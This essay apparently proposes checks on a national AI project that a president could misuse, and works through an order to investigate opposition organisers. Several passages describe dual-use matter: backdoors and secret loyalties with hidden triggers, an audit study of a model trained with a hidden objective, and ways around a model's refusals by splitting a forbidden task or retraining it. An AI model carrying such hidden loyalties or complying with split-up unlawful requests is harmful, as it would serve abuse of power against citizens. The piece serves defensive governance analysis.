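Requiring three of five independent keyholders to approve an order stops most unlawful orders and very few lawful ones. If the president picks loyalists, the same rule makes abuse more likely than a single loyal keyholder would. Requiring all five to approve helps even then, but it blocks two in five lawful emergency orders. It is better to have the legislature, the courts and the opposition each choose some of the keyholders than to add more keys.

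Keyholders also have to understand what they are approving. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a British welfare system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no real way to object, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque system. Keyholders who read only the project's own AI-written summary of an order would be relying on an opaque system much as those staff did.

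Developers could also train the model to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them, an idea O'Keefe and colleagues develop in *Law-Following AI* (2025). This would restore some of the resistance that human officials now provide, and it would apply everywhere the model is used. But an official could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, first for a list of donors, then for their travel records and then for their unpaid taxes. Engineers with access to the weights could also retrain the model to comply. And where the law is unclear, somebody has to decide how the model interprets it, which gives that person some of a judge's power.

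A flat ban on certain uses is easier to test. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest barring AI from decisions that need human judgement, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. A ban on using AI to choose people for investigation because of their politics would suit a national project. If the company or agency that trained the model set these bans, it would still be limiting elected officials, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. That complaint is much weaker if the legislature writes the limits.

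Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, which are harder to find than other kinds of tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026) separates systematic political bias from backdoors, in which a trigger sets off harmful behaviour, and from more sophisticated secret loyalties. It gives the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a particular marker on the battlefield. Bias appears across many answers, so an auditor can find it by sampling. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ possible four-word triggers, and an auditor running a million tests a second would need about 317 years to try them all.

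Auditors therefore need to see how engineers made the model as well as how it answers questions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. A government that classified its training data would leave outside auditors in the fourth team's position.

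Giving the legislature and the courts equal access to the best model would help them examine the executive's claims. Officials could supply them with a weaker version, so an outside body could compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy's weights and check that the fingerprints match. That would prove the copies were the same, but if the model had a hidden loyalty, every copy would have it. The legislature and the courts would also need chips and engineers of their own, and each extra copy would give spies another target.

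Whistleblowers can reveal what audits miss if they have somebody to tell. Staff on a secret project could commit a crime by going to a newspaper, so the law has to name people outside the executive who have security clearance and can receive their reports, such as a judge or a committee on which the opposition sits. Inspectors inside the executive are easier to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. Automation also makes whistleblowing a weaker safeguard, because a project with five human employees has few people who could speak up.

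Expiry dates are meant to stop powers from outlasting their purpose. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that AI systems adopted in a crisis can make exceptional authority routine, and they recommend clauses that end that authority automatically and review boards that can revoke it sooner. American emergency law shows that how a power is renewed matters more than its deadline. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency early, but in practice it needs two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. An AI power should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to renew it.

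Adding more governance bodies can defeat the purpose. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall, and they want central bodies that are small and powerful. Forethought questions whether checks inside a single project would hold, since they are only a policy that its leaders could drop, whereas competing companies restrain one another because each has to survive. It had seen no plan that seemed robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring such checks.

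### An order to investigate the opposition

Suppose that six weeks before an election, a president tells the director of a national AI project to use the system to search the tax, travel and telephone records of 2,000 opposition organisers and donors, find those who would be easiest to charge with something, and draft the case files. If a human analyst needed a 40-hour week for each person, the job would take 500 analysts four weeks. With AI, five people could supervise it in a day or two.

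| Stage | Project without checks | Project with checks |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | The director accepts it orally | The director has to enter it in a log that the legislature's inspector can read |
| The system receives the task | It does the work, because engineers trained it to obey the director | It refuses, because the task selects people by their politics |
| The director tries again | No need | An override needs three of five keys |
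| Staff learn of the order | They have nobody outside to tell | They can go to a named judge or committee |
| The files are ready | Prosecutors receive them with no sign of how the system chose the names | A court can use its own copy of the model to examine how the names were chosen |
| Afterwards | The power remains | The authority lapses after 30 days without a vote |

In the project without checks, each case might look sound on its own. A few of the 2,000 probably did underpay their taxes, and a judge who saw one file would not know that nobody had searched the records of the president's supporters. The election could be over before defence lawyers noticed a pattern.

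In the project with checks, independent keyholders would approve the override about 6% of the time. A president who had already replaced them with loyalists would succeed about 84% of the time. If the inspector then had an even chance of spotting the order in the log and getting a court to stop it, the president's chance would fall to 42%. That is still high, and it would return to 84% if the president's party controlled the legislature and had chosen an inspector who would ignore the order.

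A determined president could also declare an emergency, classify the log and order engineers to remove the model's refusals. But this would take several further acts, some hard to hide, and involve more people. Opponents would have a chance to go to court before the election, provided that judges acted within days. In one of Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon, they took months.

A court order also needs somebody to carry it out. In Seoul, the lawmakers' vote counted because the troops withdrew when it passed. If the president's AI ran the police and the army and obeyed only the president, a judge could forbid the prosecutions, but nobody would enforce the ruling. Governments should therefore prove that the checks work in ordinary offices before automating the police and the army, which would have to uphold them. Until then, they should keep enough human police officers and soldiers that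 an unlawful order would fail if those people refused to carry it out.
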